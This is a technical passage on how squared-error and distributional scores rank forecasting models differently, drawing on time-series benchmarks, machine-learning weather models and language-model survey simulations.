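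Suppose a series drifts away from zero and settles at either +10 or −10. From a current value of +1, it ends at +10 in 80% of cases and at −10 in the other 20%. A recursive model learns that positive values tend to grow, so its forecast rises to +10. A direct model trained on squared error learns the average ending, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, where the series never settles. The direct forecast has an MSE of 64 and the recursive forecast has an MSE of 80. But if half of the starts are at −1, with the odds reversed, the recursive forecasts match the pooled distribution of endings exactly.

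The difference depends on the step-by-step rule being nonlinear. If each value is 0.9 times the last one plus noise, repeating the one-step forecast 20 times multiplies the current value by 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The result is also the conditional mean, so a perfect recursive model's forecast is as flat as a perfect direct model's.

Green and colleagues calculated how often each method had the lowest MSE and how often it had the lowest W1, then averaged these shares over the nine data sets and the simulated system.

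| Method | Share of lowest-MSE places | Share of lowest-W1 places |
|---|---|---|
| Direct point model | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive point model | 19% | 39% |
| Direct generative model, mean | 19% | 2% |
| Direct generative model, one sample | 0% | 49% |
| Recursive generative model, mean | 1% | 0% |
| Recursive generative model, one sample | 0% | 3% |

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Recursive point models had 92% of the lowest-W1 results on Weather but 13% on PEMS08, where single samples from direct generative models had 86%. Recursive models sometimes had the best point accuracy too, with 38% of the lowest-MSE results on both Weather and exchange rates, more than direct point models had.

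One reason is that a direct method may have more to estimate. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) simulated several kinds of series and found that fitting separate parameters for every horizon made forecasts vary a lot with the training sample. The paper's method, which shares parameters across horizons, cut that variance by roughly 40 to 55% at the highest noise level. On a linear series, however, plain recursion had a lower total error than the paper's method.

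### Choosing among near-ties

Green and colleagues turn their results into a rule for choosing a model:

1. Find the model with the lowest MSE on validation data, meaning data kept apart from training.
2. Keep every model whose MSE is within a tolerance of it, such as 5%.
3. Choose the one with the lowest W1. For models that issue distributions, reject any with clearly worse coverage or needlessly wide intervals.

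They advise a tolerance near zero where small differences in error matter, and a larger one for simulation, stress testing and long-range planning.

The published gains don't show how much choosing the model with the lowest W1 would help on new data. The experiments trained on the first 80% of each series and evaluated on the last 20%, and the paper describes no separate validation portion. The same windows were therefore used to choose the model and to measure its advantage, so some of that advantage is luck. Suppose ten candidates fit equally well, and sampling noise moves each measured W1 by about 10%. If the noise is independent, the lowest of the ten will be about 15% below the true value on average, and this apparent gain would vanish on new data. Real candidates are evaluated on the same outcomes, so their errors are related and the bias should be smaller, but we can't tell from these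 experiments how much smaller.

Each evaluation used 1,000 windows, but they provide weaker evidence than that number suggests. The exchange-rate series has 7,588 values, so its last 20% contains only about 1,300 possible starting points. The windows therefore overlap heavily and cover a single stretch of history. The experiments also chose the best model separately for each horizon. A single model used for all 200 steps can't achieve all of those gains, and switching models by horizon produces a path that combines forecasts from several models.

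The paths matter because W1 ignores time order. Green and colleagues compared a simulated path with a shuffled copy of itself and found that the shuffling barely affected W1. When they repeated the 5% analysis with order-sensitive measures, the opportunities shrank. Under dynamic time warping, the median gain was 7%, and only 10% of cases were successes. For one order-preserving version of the Wasserstein distance, the success rate was 4%. They note that these measures follow pointwise error more closely, which leaves less room for a near-tied model to look better.

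A third problem is that a 5% band can include most of the leading models. *It's TIME* (2026), a benchmark of 50 new data sets, scores point forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a model's absolute error by that of a simple reference forecast. On one data set, all twelve models scored between 0.765 and 0.800, a range of less than 5%. This example slightly overstates the problem, because a 5% difference in MSE is only about 2.5% in RMSE, and MASE isn't squared. Even so, seven of the twelve models were within 2.5% of the best. On the same benchmark, *t₀* (2026) reports that its model ranked fifth by CRPS but was only 3.5% behind the leader.

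If differences of a few per cent are mostly noise, little is lost by ignoring the MSE ranking within the band. But a user for whom a 2% difference matters, such as an electricity trader, would lose the whole margin between a leading model and an average one.

Green and colleagues have a stronger answer to the suspicion that a better W1 just means vaguer forecasts. As noted earlier, among models that issue distributions, the best-fitting near-tie had much wider intervals only for exchange rates. They also measured how often 80% intervals contained the outcome. On average, this share moved closer to 80% on all five data sets tested, though the median change was zero or close to it. These checks suggest the rule does little harm to calibration, but they don't address luck because they use the same evaluation windows.

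The rule also applies only to models that someone has already trained. Stretching the lowest-MSE forecasts away from their average, as in the earlier normal example, would add candidates with little extra computation, but the list included none of these.

### When RMSE and CRPS disagree

Most benchmarks that measure more than point error use the CRPS instead of comparing pooled values. The same forecast distribution can be best on both RMSE and CRPS, so a disagreement between them suggests faults in the models rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

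*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose models and four classical methods on data that did not exist when the models made their forecasts. The results cover ten data sets for June 2026. The researchers ranked all twelve methods on each data set, then averaged the ranks.

| Model | Average rank by RMSE | Average rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
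| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

TimesFM-2.5 was the best of the twelve models on RMSE and the worst of the eight general-purpose models on CRPS. Toto-1.0 had the second-best CRPS rank but the worst RMSE rank, behind even a forecast that repeats the previous season. Its rank by percentage error, which the benchmark computes from the median forecast, was 5.05, better than its RMSE rank. Toto's distributions were probably good in the middle but had a few extreme values that distorted the mean.

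This ranking is fragile. In a later snapshot, Chronos-2 ranked first of the eight models on CRPS, while TimesFM-2.5 still ranked first on squared error. Chronos-2 also ranked first on CRPS in three older benchmarks with fixed test data. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to models performing differently as conditions change. The way outputs are converted into quantiles could also contribute. For models that return a single number, the paper describes one treatment that puts all the probability on that number and another that builds a spread around it, and the resulting CRPS could differ a great deal.

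Many disagreements between ranks reflect only small differences in score. On another data set in *It's TIME*, the model ranked first by MASE was seventh by CRPS, but its CRPS was only 1.7% above the lowest.

Training objectives can also make the two rankings differ. In *Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series*, Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues (2024) tested their model on intensive-care records. On the MIMIC-III data, it had a better CRPS than Neural-Flows (0.296 against 0.308) but a worse MSE (0.517 against 0.479), although the MSE difference is within the variation between runs. They note that a model trained on the likelihood of a normal distribution is in effect trained partly on squared error. A model that learns a more flexible distribution also has to get its shape and dependencies right, which can make its mean less accurate.

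### Adding a distributional term to the training loss

Instead of choosing among finished models, a developer can train a model to fit the distribution. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DistDF*, used the loss

loss = γ · (Wasserstein term) + (1 − γ) · MSE

Their Wasserstein term compares real pairs of past and future with pairs of the same past and the model's forecast, using only means and covariances. It therefore penalises forecasts that vary too little or have the wrong relationship to the past. The table gives the test MSE for two neural networks, TimeBridge and Fredformer.

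| γ | TimeBridge, electricity | Fredformer, electricity | TimeBridge, weather | Fredformer, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MSE only) | 0.176 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.261 |
| 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.257 |
| 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.196 | 0.254 | 0.261 |
| 1 (Wasserstein only) | 0.197 | 0.239 | 0.265 | 0.268 |

A small weight on the Wasserstein term lowered MSE by 1% to 4%, which is consistent with the theorem because trained networks don't predict the conditional mean perfectly. Using the Wasserstein term alone raised MSE by 3% to 25%. Wang and colleagues report only MSE and mean absolute error, so their results measure the loss of accuracy but not the improvement in fit.

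*Beyond the Mean* (Mohammadi-Seif, Soares and colleagues, 2026) measures both point accuracy and distributional fit, but on ordinary prediction tasks instead of time series. The researchers added either W1 or the Cramér distance (also called the integrated quadratic distance) to an RMSE loss. Each entry in the table is RMSE followed by W1.

| Training loss | Two synthetic data sets | Four real tables of data | Four sets of hard images |
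|---|---|---|---|
| MSE only | 2.70 / 2.20 | 0.346 / 0.126 | 1.114 / 0.331 |
| RMSE + Cramér, tuned weight | 2.77 / 1.73 | 0.324 / 0.085 | 1.150 / 0.279 |
| RMSE + W1, tuned weight | 2.62 / 1.80 | 0.330 / 0.083 | 1.162 / 0.258 |
| RMSE + W1, weight 1 | 3.65 / 0.30 | 0.367 / 0.081 | 1.208 / 0.170 |

The two synthetic data sets test the theory. In both, the input reveals the size of the outcome but not its sign, so the conditional mean is always zero. Always forecasting zero would give an average RMSE of about 2.64, close to the 2.70 of the model trained on MSE. A perfect distributional fit should have an RMSE about 1.41 times that of the zero forecast, or 3.73, when the sign is a random guess. The model with full weight on W1 reached 3.65 with a nearly perfect fit.

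On the real tables, a modest weight improved both scores, as it did for Wang and colleagues. The image task was to predict how badly a classifier would do on each picture. The researchers had scaled the targets to a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so always forecasting the average should give an RMSE of about 1, but every model had a higher RMSE. The model with the best W1 had learned the distribution of difficulty, but there was little evidence that it could tell which pictures were difficult.

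Mohammadi-Seif and colleagues also warn of a "tuning trap". On noisy data, searching for the weight that gave the lowest combined loss tended to shrink the distributional term, which moved the forecasts back towards the mean. This happens partly because a smaller weight lowers the total loss even if the forecasts stay the same.

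## Smooth weather forecasts

The pull towards the mean blurs forecast weather maps. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast and several other machine-learning models matched or beat the leading physics-based system at forecasts up to ten days ahead. Those models learned by minimising squared error, and their maps are much smoother than real weather, with storms that are too weak.

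### The double penalty

Suppose ten towns lie in a row and a storm drops 10 mm of rain on the third and fourth. One forecaster predicts a storm of the right size but puts it over the seventh and eighth towns. Her forecast is off by 10 mm in four towns, the two where it rained and the two where she predicted rain. A forecaster who predicts no rain is off by 10 mm in only two.

| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | RMSE (mm) | W1 (mm) |
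|---|---|---|---|
| Right storm, wrong place | 400 | 6.3 | 0 |
| No storm | 200 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 5 mm in all four towns | 100 | 3.2 | 2 |

Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The last row is the conditional mean given that the storm is equally likely to hit either pair of towns. It has the lowest RMSE, but it predicts moderate rain over twice the area instead of a heavy storm.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give a version for waves. Suppose the real weather contains a wave of amplitude A, and the forecast contains the same wave shifted by a phase φ. The average squared error over one wavelength is

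A²(1 − cos φ)

Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of A²/2. Omission therefore has the lower error once cos φ falls below ½, when the shift passes 60 degrees, or one sixth of a wavelength. Garg and colleagues put the changeover at about half a wavelength, but that does not follow from their formula. At half a wavelength, the forecast's crests lie on the real troughs and the error is 2A², four times the error from omitting the wave.

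A model can also reduce the wave's amplitude instead of removing the wave. If the real wave has amplitude A and is equally likely to be ahead of or behind the forecast position by φ, the average of the two possibilities is a wave of amplitude A cos φ. When φ is one sixth of a wavelength, this averaged wave has half the real amplitude and a mean squared error of 0.375A², compared with 0.5A² for forecasting either the full wave or no wave.

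The same displacement produces far more error for small features. A 50 km shift is a quarter of a 200 km wave and gives a squared error of A², twice the error from leaving the wave out. For an 8,000 km wave of the same amplitude, the error is less than a thousandth of A². Minimising squared error therefore preserves large weather systems but weakens small ones.

Forecasters have tried to reduce the penalty with neighbourhood scores, which compare how much of the area around each point has, say, heavy rain in the forecast and in the observations. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) finds that two of these scores still favour forecasts that are too uniform.

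### Squared error at each spatial scale

Any global weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths. The wavenumber counts how many waves fit around the globe, so waves with wavenumber 100 are about 400 km long. A power spectrum lists how much of the map's variance, which meteorologists often call energy, comes from each wavenumber. The squared errors at different wavenumbers simply add up, so the earlier split of MSE into a spread part and a correlation part applies to each one:

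MSE = Σ over scales [ (σf − σy)² + 2σfσy(1 − ρ) ]

Here σf and σy are the standard deviations of the forecast and the real map at one scale, and ρ, the coherence, is the correlation between the two maps at that scale. The first part is the amplitude error and the second is the coherence error. As before, the squared error is lowest when σf = ρσy, but this now holds separately at every scale.

Suppose the real map has large waves with a standard deviation of 10 and small waves with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster can predict the large waves with a coherence of 0.98 and the small ones with a coherence of only 0.3. To minimise RMSE, she keeps 98% of the amplitude of the large waves and 30% of the amplitude of the small ones, so her map has only 9% of the small waves' variance. Her RMSE is 2.21. Restoring both to full amplitude raises her RMSE by 5%, to 2.32.

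The smooth forecast's overall standard deviation is 9.8, compared with 10.05 for the real map. A pooled comparison of all values would therefore show almost no difference, even though most of the fine detail is gone. The spectrum shows this loss, but it doesn't account for where the waves are, just as a pooled score doesn't account for which forecast belongs to which case.

Subich and colleagues observed the fading during training by following 400 km waves in the temperature forecasts of a coarse version of GraphCast. The ratio of forecast to real amplitude soon settled close to the coherence, and the two then moved together. The model first blurred the waves, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. Training on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead added more blur at longer lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks).

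Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models with very different designs, all trained on squared error. The models' five-day forecasts had less than half the real energy at wavelengths around 500 km. By day 15, the shortfall extended to wavelengths of about 1,300 km.

### Changing the loss

Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's weather service, replaced σfσy in the coherence part of the formula with the larger of σf² and σy². Under ordinary squared error, a model can reduce the coherence part by fading its waves. Under the new loss, fading leaves that part unchanged and increases the amplitude part, so the real amplitude is best whatever the coherence. In the example above, the small waves add 1.4 to the new loss at full amplitude and 1.89 when faded to 30%.

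They continued training the published GraphCast model with this loss for about 26 GPU-days, using 2016–2021 data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and tested it on 2022. They judged its detail by effective resolution, the shortest wavelength at which a model still behaves realistically. In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast had lost a quarter of the real energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km. The retrained model had no comparable deficit, but it had too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km.

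The headline improvement from 1,250 km to 160 km therefore compares two different faults, and they acknowledge that the 25% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The spectra still leave little doubt that the retrained model was much sharper. Further training with ordinary squared or absolute error did not remove the blur, so the sharpening came from the change of loss.

The effect on RMSE is harder to judge because Subich and colleagues report it only for the average of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart and valid at the same time. The RMSE of that average changed little overall, though the original model had the advantage at short lead times and the retrained one gained at long lead times. Averaging nine forecasts removes much of the unpredictable detail from either model, so this result is weak evidence about a single forecast. By the formula, restoring a single forecast's full amplitude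 without improving its coherence must raise its squared error.

They also scored the nine forecasts as a group with the CRPS. The table covers geopotential at 500 hPa, which describes the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, and the west–east wind at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up.

| Further training | Geopotential, 2.5 days | 5 days | 7.5 days | Wind, 2.5 days | 5 days | 7.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
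| None | 31.0 | 84.3 | 162.5 | 0.823 | 1.340 | 1.904 |
| Squared error | 31.3 | 82.1 | 155.7 | 0.819 | 1.335 | 1.886 |
| Absolute error | 30.0 | 80.6 | 155.4 | 0.811 | 1.313 | 1.859 |
| New loss | 30.6 | 80.5 | 153.3 | 0.832 | 1.341 | 1.882 |

At 7.5 days, the new loss improved the geopotential score by 5.7%, but further training on ordinary squared error had already improved it by 4.2%. For wind, absolute error was the best loss at every lead time. The new loss made forecasts sharper while worsening CRPS little or not at all, but most of the improvement in CRPS came from the extra training.

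The benefit was clearest in storms. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original GraphCast forecast winds that were too weak, and the shortfall grew with lead time. The retrained model's storms were about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, the best estimates of the actual weather. The two models had equivalent position errors. Five days before Hurricane Ian, both put the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but only the original made it unrealistically weak.

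Subich and colleagues also compared the sorted wind speeds of five-day forecasts with those at North American weather stations, the same rank-by-rank comparison that W1 averages. The original model's winds were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer, while the retrained model's matched the analyses. The analyses were also too calm, with a 98th percentile of about 10 m/s in winter against 11.5 m/s at the stations, so a model trained on them could hardly do better. Both models reproduced the distribution of temperatures about equally well, because temperature near the ground depends heavily on elevation, which the models receive as an input. Retraining worsened the CRPS for rain at short lead times, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it badly.

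### A regional model against weather stations

In *Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025), Adamov, Oskarsson and colleagues trained a neural network on squared error to forecast hourly weather over the Alps on a 2.2 km grid. They compared it with the Swiss weather service's physics-based model over one year, for forecasts up to five days ahead, measuring both RMSE and Wasserstein distance against the same 158 Swiss stations. For the Wasserstein distance, they pooled all station values at each lead time.

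| Variable | RMSE | Wasserstein distance, neural network | Wasserstein distance, physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Neural network lower | Grows with lead time | Flat |
| Surface pressure | Neural network lower | Does not grow | Grows |
| Temperature | Similar for 12 hours, then physics-based model lower | Grows | Falls |
| Rain | Neural network lower after a few hours | Not computed | Not computed |

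The two Wasserstein columns describe trends, so they don't establish which model was closer to the stations at a given hour.

The conflict is clearest for wind. The neural network had the lower RMSE, but its pooled distribution diverged from the observed one. It forecast too few winds above 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s. The physics-based model also forecast too few, but its shortfall was smaller.

Surface pressure is smooth and easy to predict, and the neural network did well on both measures. The measures also agreed on temperature, where both favoured the physics-based model at longer lead times. The neural network's cold bias grew with lead time, while the physics-based model's shrank. Apart from bias, their errors were about the same size. Bias worsens both kinds of score, as shown earlier.

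For rain, Adamov and colleagues left out the Wasserstein distance because most values are zero. By other measures, the neural network forecast rain of at least 0.1 mm an hour too often, and rain of at least 1 mm or 5 mm an hour too rarely. The ten-town example has the same pattern, with a heavy storm spread into light rain. Adamov and colleagues attribute the network's low RMSE for rain mostly to it forecasting less rain.

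Part of the mismatch with the stations comes from altitude rather than blur, because Adamov and colleagues interpolated both models' grids to the stations without correcting for height differences, which matter in the Alps. Both models' distributions closely matched the gridded analyses. In flatter Denmark, a similar network matched the station distributions well, including the tails, and had slightly lower errors than a physics-based model for the first 12 hours.

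Extending the Swiss network's training from 4-hour to 12-hour sequences generally lowered its RMSE but smoothed its maps further. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) describes a similar problem in two networks that forecast satellite images of clouds a few hours ahead. After three hours, even the sharper network had a coarser effective resolution than a physics-based model. The other network added false detail at scales of around 50 km, and training it over several steps to fix this would have increased the blur.

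### Ensembles in 2026

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time that differ because of small random changes. Users who want a low RMSE can use its smooth average, and those who want realistic maps can use its sharp individual members. ECMWF now runs a machine-learning ensemble, AIFS-ENS. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes it as trained on a version of the CRPS, with a grid of about 0.25 degrees. Its members start from the initial conditions of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which have a finer grid of about 0.1 degrees.

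Garg and colleagues compared ten models from 30 starting dates. AIFS, FengWu and FuXi, which were trained on squared error, had the lowest RMSE for geopotential at most lead times. The study scored the wind spectrum at the same height with an index that equals 1 when the energy is right at every scale. The last column converts this index into the typical factor by which the energy at a given scale was wrong.

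| Model | Training loss | Spectral index, day 5 | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS | 0.977 | 1.1 |
| AIFS-ENS | CRPS | 0.946 | 1.3 |
| Atlas | Diffusion | 0.938 | 1.3 |
| FuXi | Squared error | 0.693 | 4 |
| AIFS | Squared error | 0.592 | 7 |
| FengWu | Squared error | 0.341 | 21 |

The other four models, all trained on squared error, scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The comparison between AIFS and AIFS-ENS is the most informative, because the two share a design, a size and their main data sources but differ in their loss. FengWu and FuXi are less clear examples, because their wind energy also drifted badly as the forecast went on, a problem mostly absent from other models trained on squared error.

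A forecast map can be unrealistic even if its spectrum is good. Atlas, an NVIDIA model that generates random samples, had too much fine-scale energy. By day 15, its winds no longer matched its pressure patterns as closely as they do in the real atmosphere.

Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) introduced Atlas in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* and tested three versions of it, each with a 56-member ensemble. All three had a lower ensemble-mean RMSE and a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables, although the advantage for geopotential faded after about 12 days. The version based on stochastic interpolants, a relative of diffusion, also beat Google DeepMind's GenCast on both scores for about a week. The version trained on the CRPS did worse than GenCast for the first two days and better around days 8 to 10. It was also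 much faster than the other two versions, taking 3.3 seconds for each six-hour step against their roughly 90.

Those RMSEs belong to the average of the members, which is smooth. The RMSE of a single member follows from a simple identity:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the members

In a well-calibrated large ensemble, the two terms on the right are equal on average. A single member's RMSE is then about 1.41 times that of the ensemble mean, the same ratio as for the random draws discussed earlier. Readers can therefore calculate the single-member error from the ensemble-mean error and the spread if a report gives both.

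In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), AIFS-ENS had a lower ensemble-mean error than the physics-based ensemble for wind at 500 hPa, but its members varied far too much at short lead times. Its single-member RMSE at those lead times must therefore have been more than 1.41 times its ensemble-mean RMSE.

Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee realistic detail. As Kossaifi and colleagues point out, the usual version scores each grid point separately, so it has the same weakness as scoring each day of a forecast separately. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) compares two versions of the model behind AIFS-ENS, one trained with the usual loss and one with a loss applied at several spatial scales. The two versions had nearly identical CRPS for every day of 2019, but the second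 had more realistic fine-scale variation, especially in geopotential. The problem is worse on finer grids. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) reports that applying the CRPS directly at high resolution produced incoherent maps. Kossaifi and colleagues addressed the problem by also applying the CRPS to the amplitude of the waves at each scale.

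Forecasting centres have published both kinds of score in research papers. Subich and colleagues work at one such centre, and Adamov and colleagues include staff of the Swiss, Danish, Swedish and Austrian weather services. Scorecards can be narrower, such as the one in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting*, which uses the CRPS and the correlation between the ensemble mean and the observed departures from normal weather. Neither score measures the pooled distribution of the forecasts or their fine-scale energy, so a model could do well on both and still produce maps that are too smooth.

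## Predicting survey answers with language models

Researchers and market-research firms now use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a real person, such as a 34-year-old graduate in Oklahoma who supports neither party, and ask the model to answer a question as that person would. Each respondent is a case, their real answer is the outcome, and the model's answer is a point forecast. When the description includes many of the person's earlier answers, researchers often call the result a digital twin.

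A pollster who wants to know what share of voters supports a tax needs only a good distributional fit, while a company choosing which customers to contact needs good individual forecasts. People with the same description often give different answers, so the two kinds of score can easily rank models differently.

### Four ways of describing a respondent

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, compared four kinds of description:

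- Demographics-only lists facts from the survey, such as age, education and income.
- Backstory has a language model turn those facts into a first-person life story.
- LLM-Heuristic has a language model choose three relevant traits and guess the respondent's level of each.
- MetaPersona, the new method, also adds three traits but chooses them from published research.

To build MetaPersona, Ye and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract links between personal attributes and behaviour from 11,638 studies of people. For each survey, their program picks the traits with the most links to both demographics and the outcome. It then draws each person's values for those traits at random from a statistical model that depends on the person's demographics. Because nobody measured these values, they add no information about the person, but they can still help if the language model makes poor use of demographics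 alone.

Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2) answered three surveys with each kind of description.

| Survey | Respondents | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation test (MIST-20) | 1,000 | Score out of 20 for telling real headlines from fake ones |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2019 | 2,915 | Agreement that government should reduce income differences, from 1 to 5 |
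| Stack Overflow developer survey, 2025 | 2,000 | Feelings about AI tools and expected use of them, each from 1 to 5 |

### Opposite rankings on income redistribution

On the redistribution question, the four methods ranked in exactly opposite orders by MAE and W1 when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answers.

| Method | MAE | W1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPersona | 0.863 | 0.524 | 0.110 |
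| Backstory | 0.881 | 0.444 | 0.157 |
| Demographics-only | 0.884 | 0.416 | 0.170 |
| LLM-Heuristic | 0.978 | 0.360 | 0.116 |

MAE and W1 rank the four methods in opposite orders. MetaPersona has the lowest MAE but the highest W1, and LLM-Heuristic has the reverse.

This is probably because demographics predict this attitude poorly. Education, for example, has a correlation of only 0.043 with support for redistribution. When answers are this hard to predict, predictions near the middle lower the MAE, while more varied predictions can improve the pool. Ye and colleagues don't report the spread of the predictions, so this explanation is an inference.

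Weighted kappa gives a third ranking. It compares the mean squared error with the value expected if the forecasts went to random respondents, as in the earlier shuffling test:

kappa = 1 − MSE / (σf² + σy² + b²)

Kappa is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts unrelated to the answers. For a given positive correlation and no bias, kappa is highest when the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, but MSE is lowest when the forecasts vary less than the outcomes. MetaPersona had the lowest MAE and the lowest kappa.

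The complete reversal occurred with only one of the three models. With GPT-5.2, LLM-Heuristic again had the worst MAE and the best W1, but the other three methods ranked in the same order on both scores. With DeepSeek-V3.2, MetaPersona was best on both scores, and only one of the six pairs of methods changed order between them.

The results on the developer survey were also mixed. MetaPersona had the lowest MAE with all three models but the lowest W1 with only two. The published W1 values for this survey are larger than the MAEs. W1 can't exceed MAE on the same scale, so the two columns must use different units.

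### Why the scores agreed on misinformation

On the misinformation test, MetaPersona had the lowest RMSE, KS and W1 with all three models. The table compares it with Demographics-only, using scores that Ye and colleagues rescaled to 0–1. The last column gives the RMSE with the bias b removed, √(RMSE² − b²), which follows from the decomposition of squared error.

| Model and method | RMSE | KS | W1 | Bias | RMSE without bias |
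|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Demographics-only | 0.310 | 0.619 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.2, MetaPersona | 0.270 | 0.346 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.243 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Demographics-only | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.184 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MetaPersona | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.065 | 0.034 | 0.209 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Demographics-only | 0.288 | 0.615 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MetaPersona | 0.242 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.238 |

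When GPT-5.2 had only demographics to work from, the simulated respondents scored 0.248 too high on average, or about five headlines out of 20. Language models probably recognise false headlines that many people miss. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that on questions with objectively correct answers, twins similarly tended to show perfect knowledge where the real people did not.

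A bias of this size makes the scores agree because W1 can never be smaller than the absolute bias. W1 averages the absolute gaps between the sorted forecasts and the sorted outcomes, and the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values:

W1 = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎| ≥ |(1/n) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎)| = |x̄ − ȳ| = |b|

The two sides are equal when the cumulative curves of forecasts and outcomes never cross, because then no gaps of opposite sign cancel out. They are equal to three decimals in four rows of the table.

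When the curves cross, we can use b and W1 to find how much of the mismatch lies in each direction. Let U be the upward gap and D the downward gap, each averaged over all respondents. Then b = U − D and W1 = U + D. For MetaPersona with Claude Haiku 4.5, U is about 0.050 and D about 0.016, so part of the simulated population scored too high and another part too low.

In a second example, from *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how strongly 340 Americans agreed, on a 5-point scale, that vaccines are safe. GPT-5.4-mini's average was 0.67 points too far towards agreement, and its W1 was also 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was 0.56 points too far towards disagreement, and its W1 was also 0.56. The Gemini 3 Flash result shows that a small bias doesn't guarantee a good fit. Its bias was only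 0.05, but its W1 was 0.38 because it put 63% of people in one category and almost nobody in the neutral one.

Subtracting the bias always lowers RMSE and W2, and usually lowers MAE, W1 and KS. MetaPersona's lead in RMSE came entirely from its smaller bias. With the bias removed, its RMSE would be 14% to 32% higher than that of Demographics-only, depending on the model. The randomly drawn traits may explain the higher error, since they add variation unrelated to the respondent.

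A researcher with real answers from 100 people could estimate the bias of Demographics-only with GPT-5.2 to within about 0.02 and subtract it. Its RMSE would fall to about 0.19, well below MetaPersona's, which is 0.27 uncorrected and 0.24 after the same correction. MetaPersona's advantage is that it needs no real answers to the question. It might also keep a better distributional fit after the correction, but we can't tell from the published scores.

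### How much of the ranking is noise

Ye and colleagues report no confidence intervals, significance tests or repeated runs, but a rough calculation can separate the large differences from the small ones. On the redistribution question, about 80% of predictions were within one point of the real answer, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the absolute errors. With 2,915 respondents, each MAE then has a standard error of about 0.015. The difference between two MAEs has a standard error of about 0.02, or less if the methods tend to make errors on the same respondents. The standard error of a difference in W1 should be similar.

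By that measure, Backstory and Demographics-only are tied on MAE, with a difference of 0.003. MetaPersona's MAE is 0.018 better than Backstory's, which is about one standard error. LLM-Heuristic's MAE is worse by 0.094, far more than sampling noise. On W1, LLM-Heuristic beats Demographics-only by 0.056 and MetaPersona trails Backstory by 0.080, and both gaps are also larger than noise. The reversal between LLM-Heuristic and the other methods is therefore reasonably secure for this set of answers, but the order of the other three on MAE could easily change in a new sample.

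Language models add another source of variation, because the same prompt can produce different answers later. Huang and Lee reran two of their prompts after one to two months. With the casually worded prompt, W1 on the vaccine-safety question fell by 0.085 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.044 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those changes are as large as several of the gaps between Ye and colleagues' methods. The misinformation results are more reliable, because MetaPersona reduced the bias by 0.117 to 0.180, and the standard error of the bias with 1,000 respondents is below 0.01.

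### Correlation and spread in digital twins

Several academic studies report both how well simulated answers track individuals' answers and how much the simulated answers vary. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They gave each person's earlier answers to a language model, which then answered the new studies as that person's "digital twin". The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model received only demographics. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

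The extra detail barely improved accuracy, from 0.746 with demographics alone to 0.748 with all the earlier answers. Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the mean absolute error to the width of the scale. They illustrate how more detail can leave accuracy unchanged with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the twins given only demographics both answer 3, each is off by 1. If the twins given all the earlier answers choose 3 and 5, each is still off by 1, but they are in the right order.

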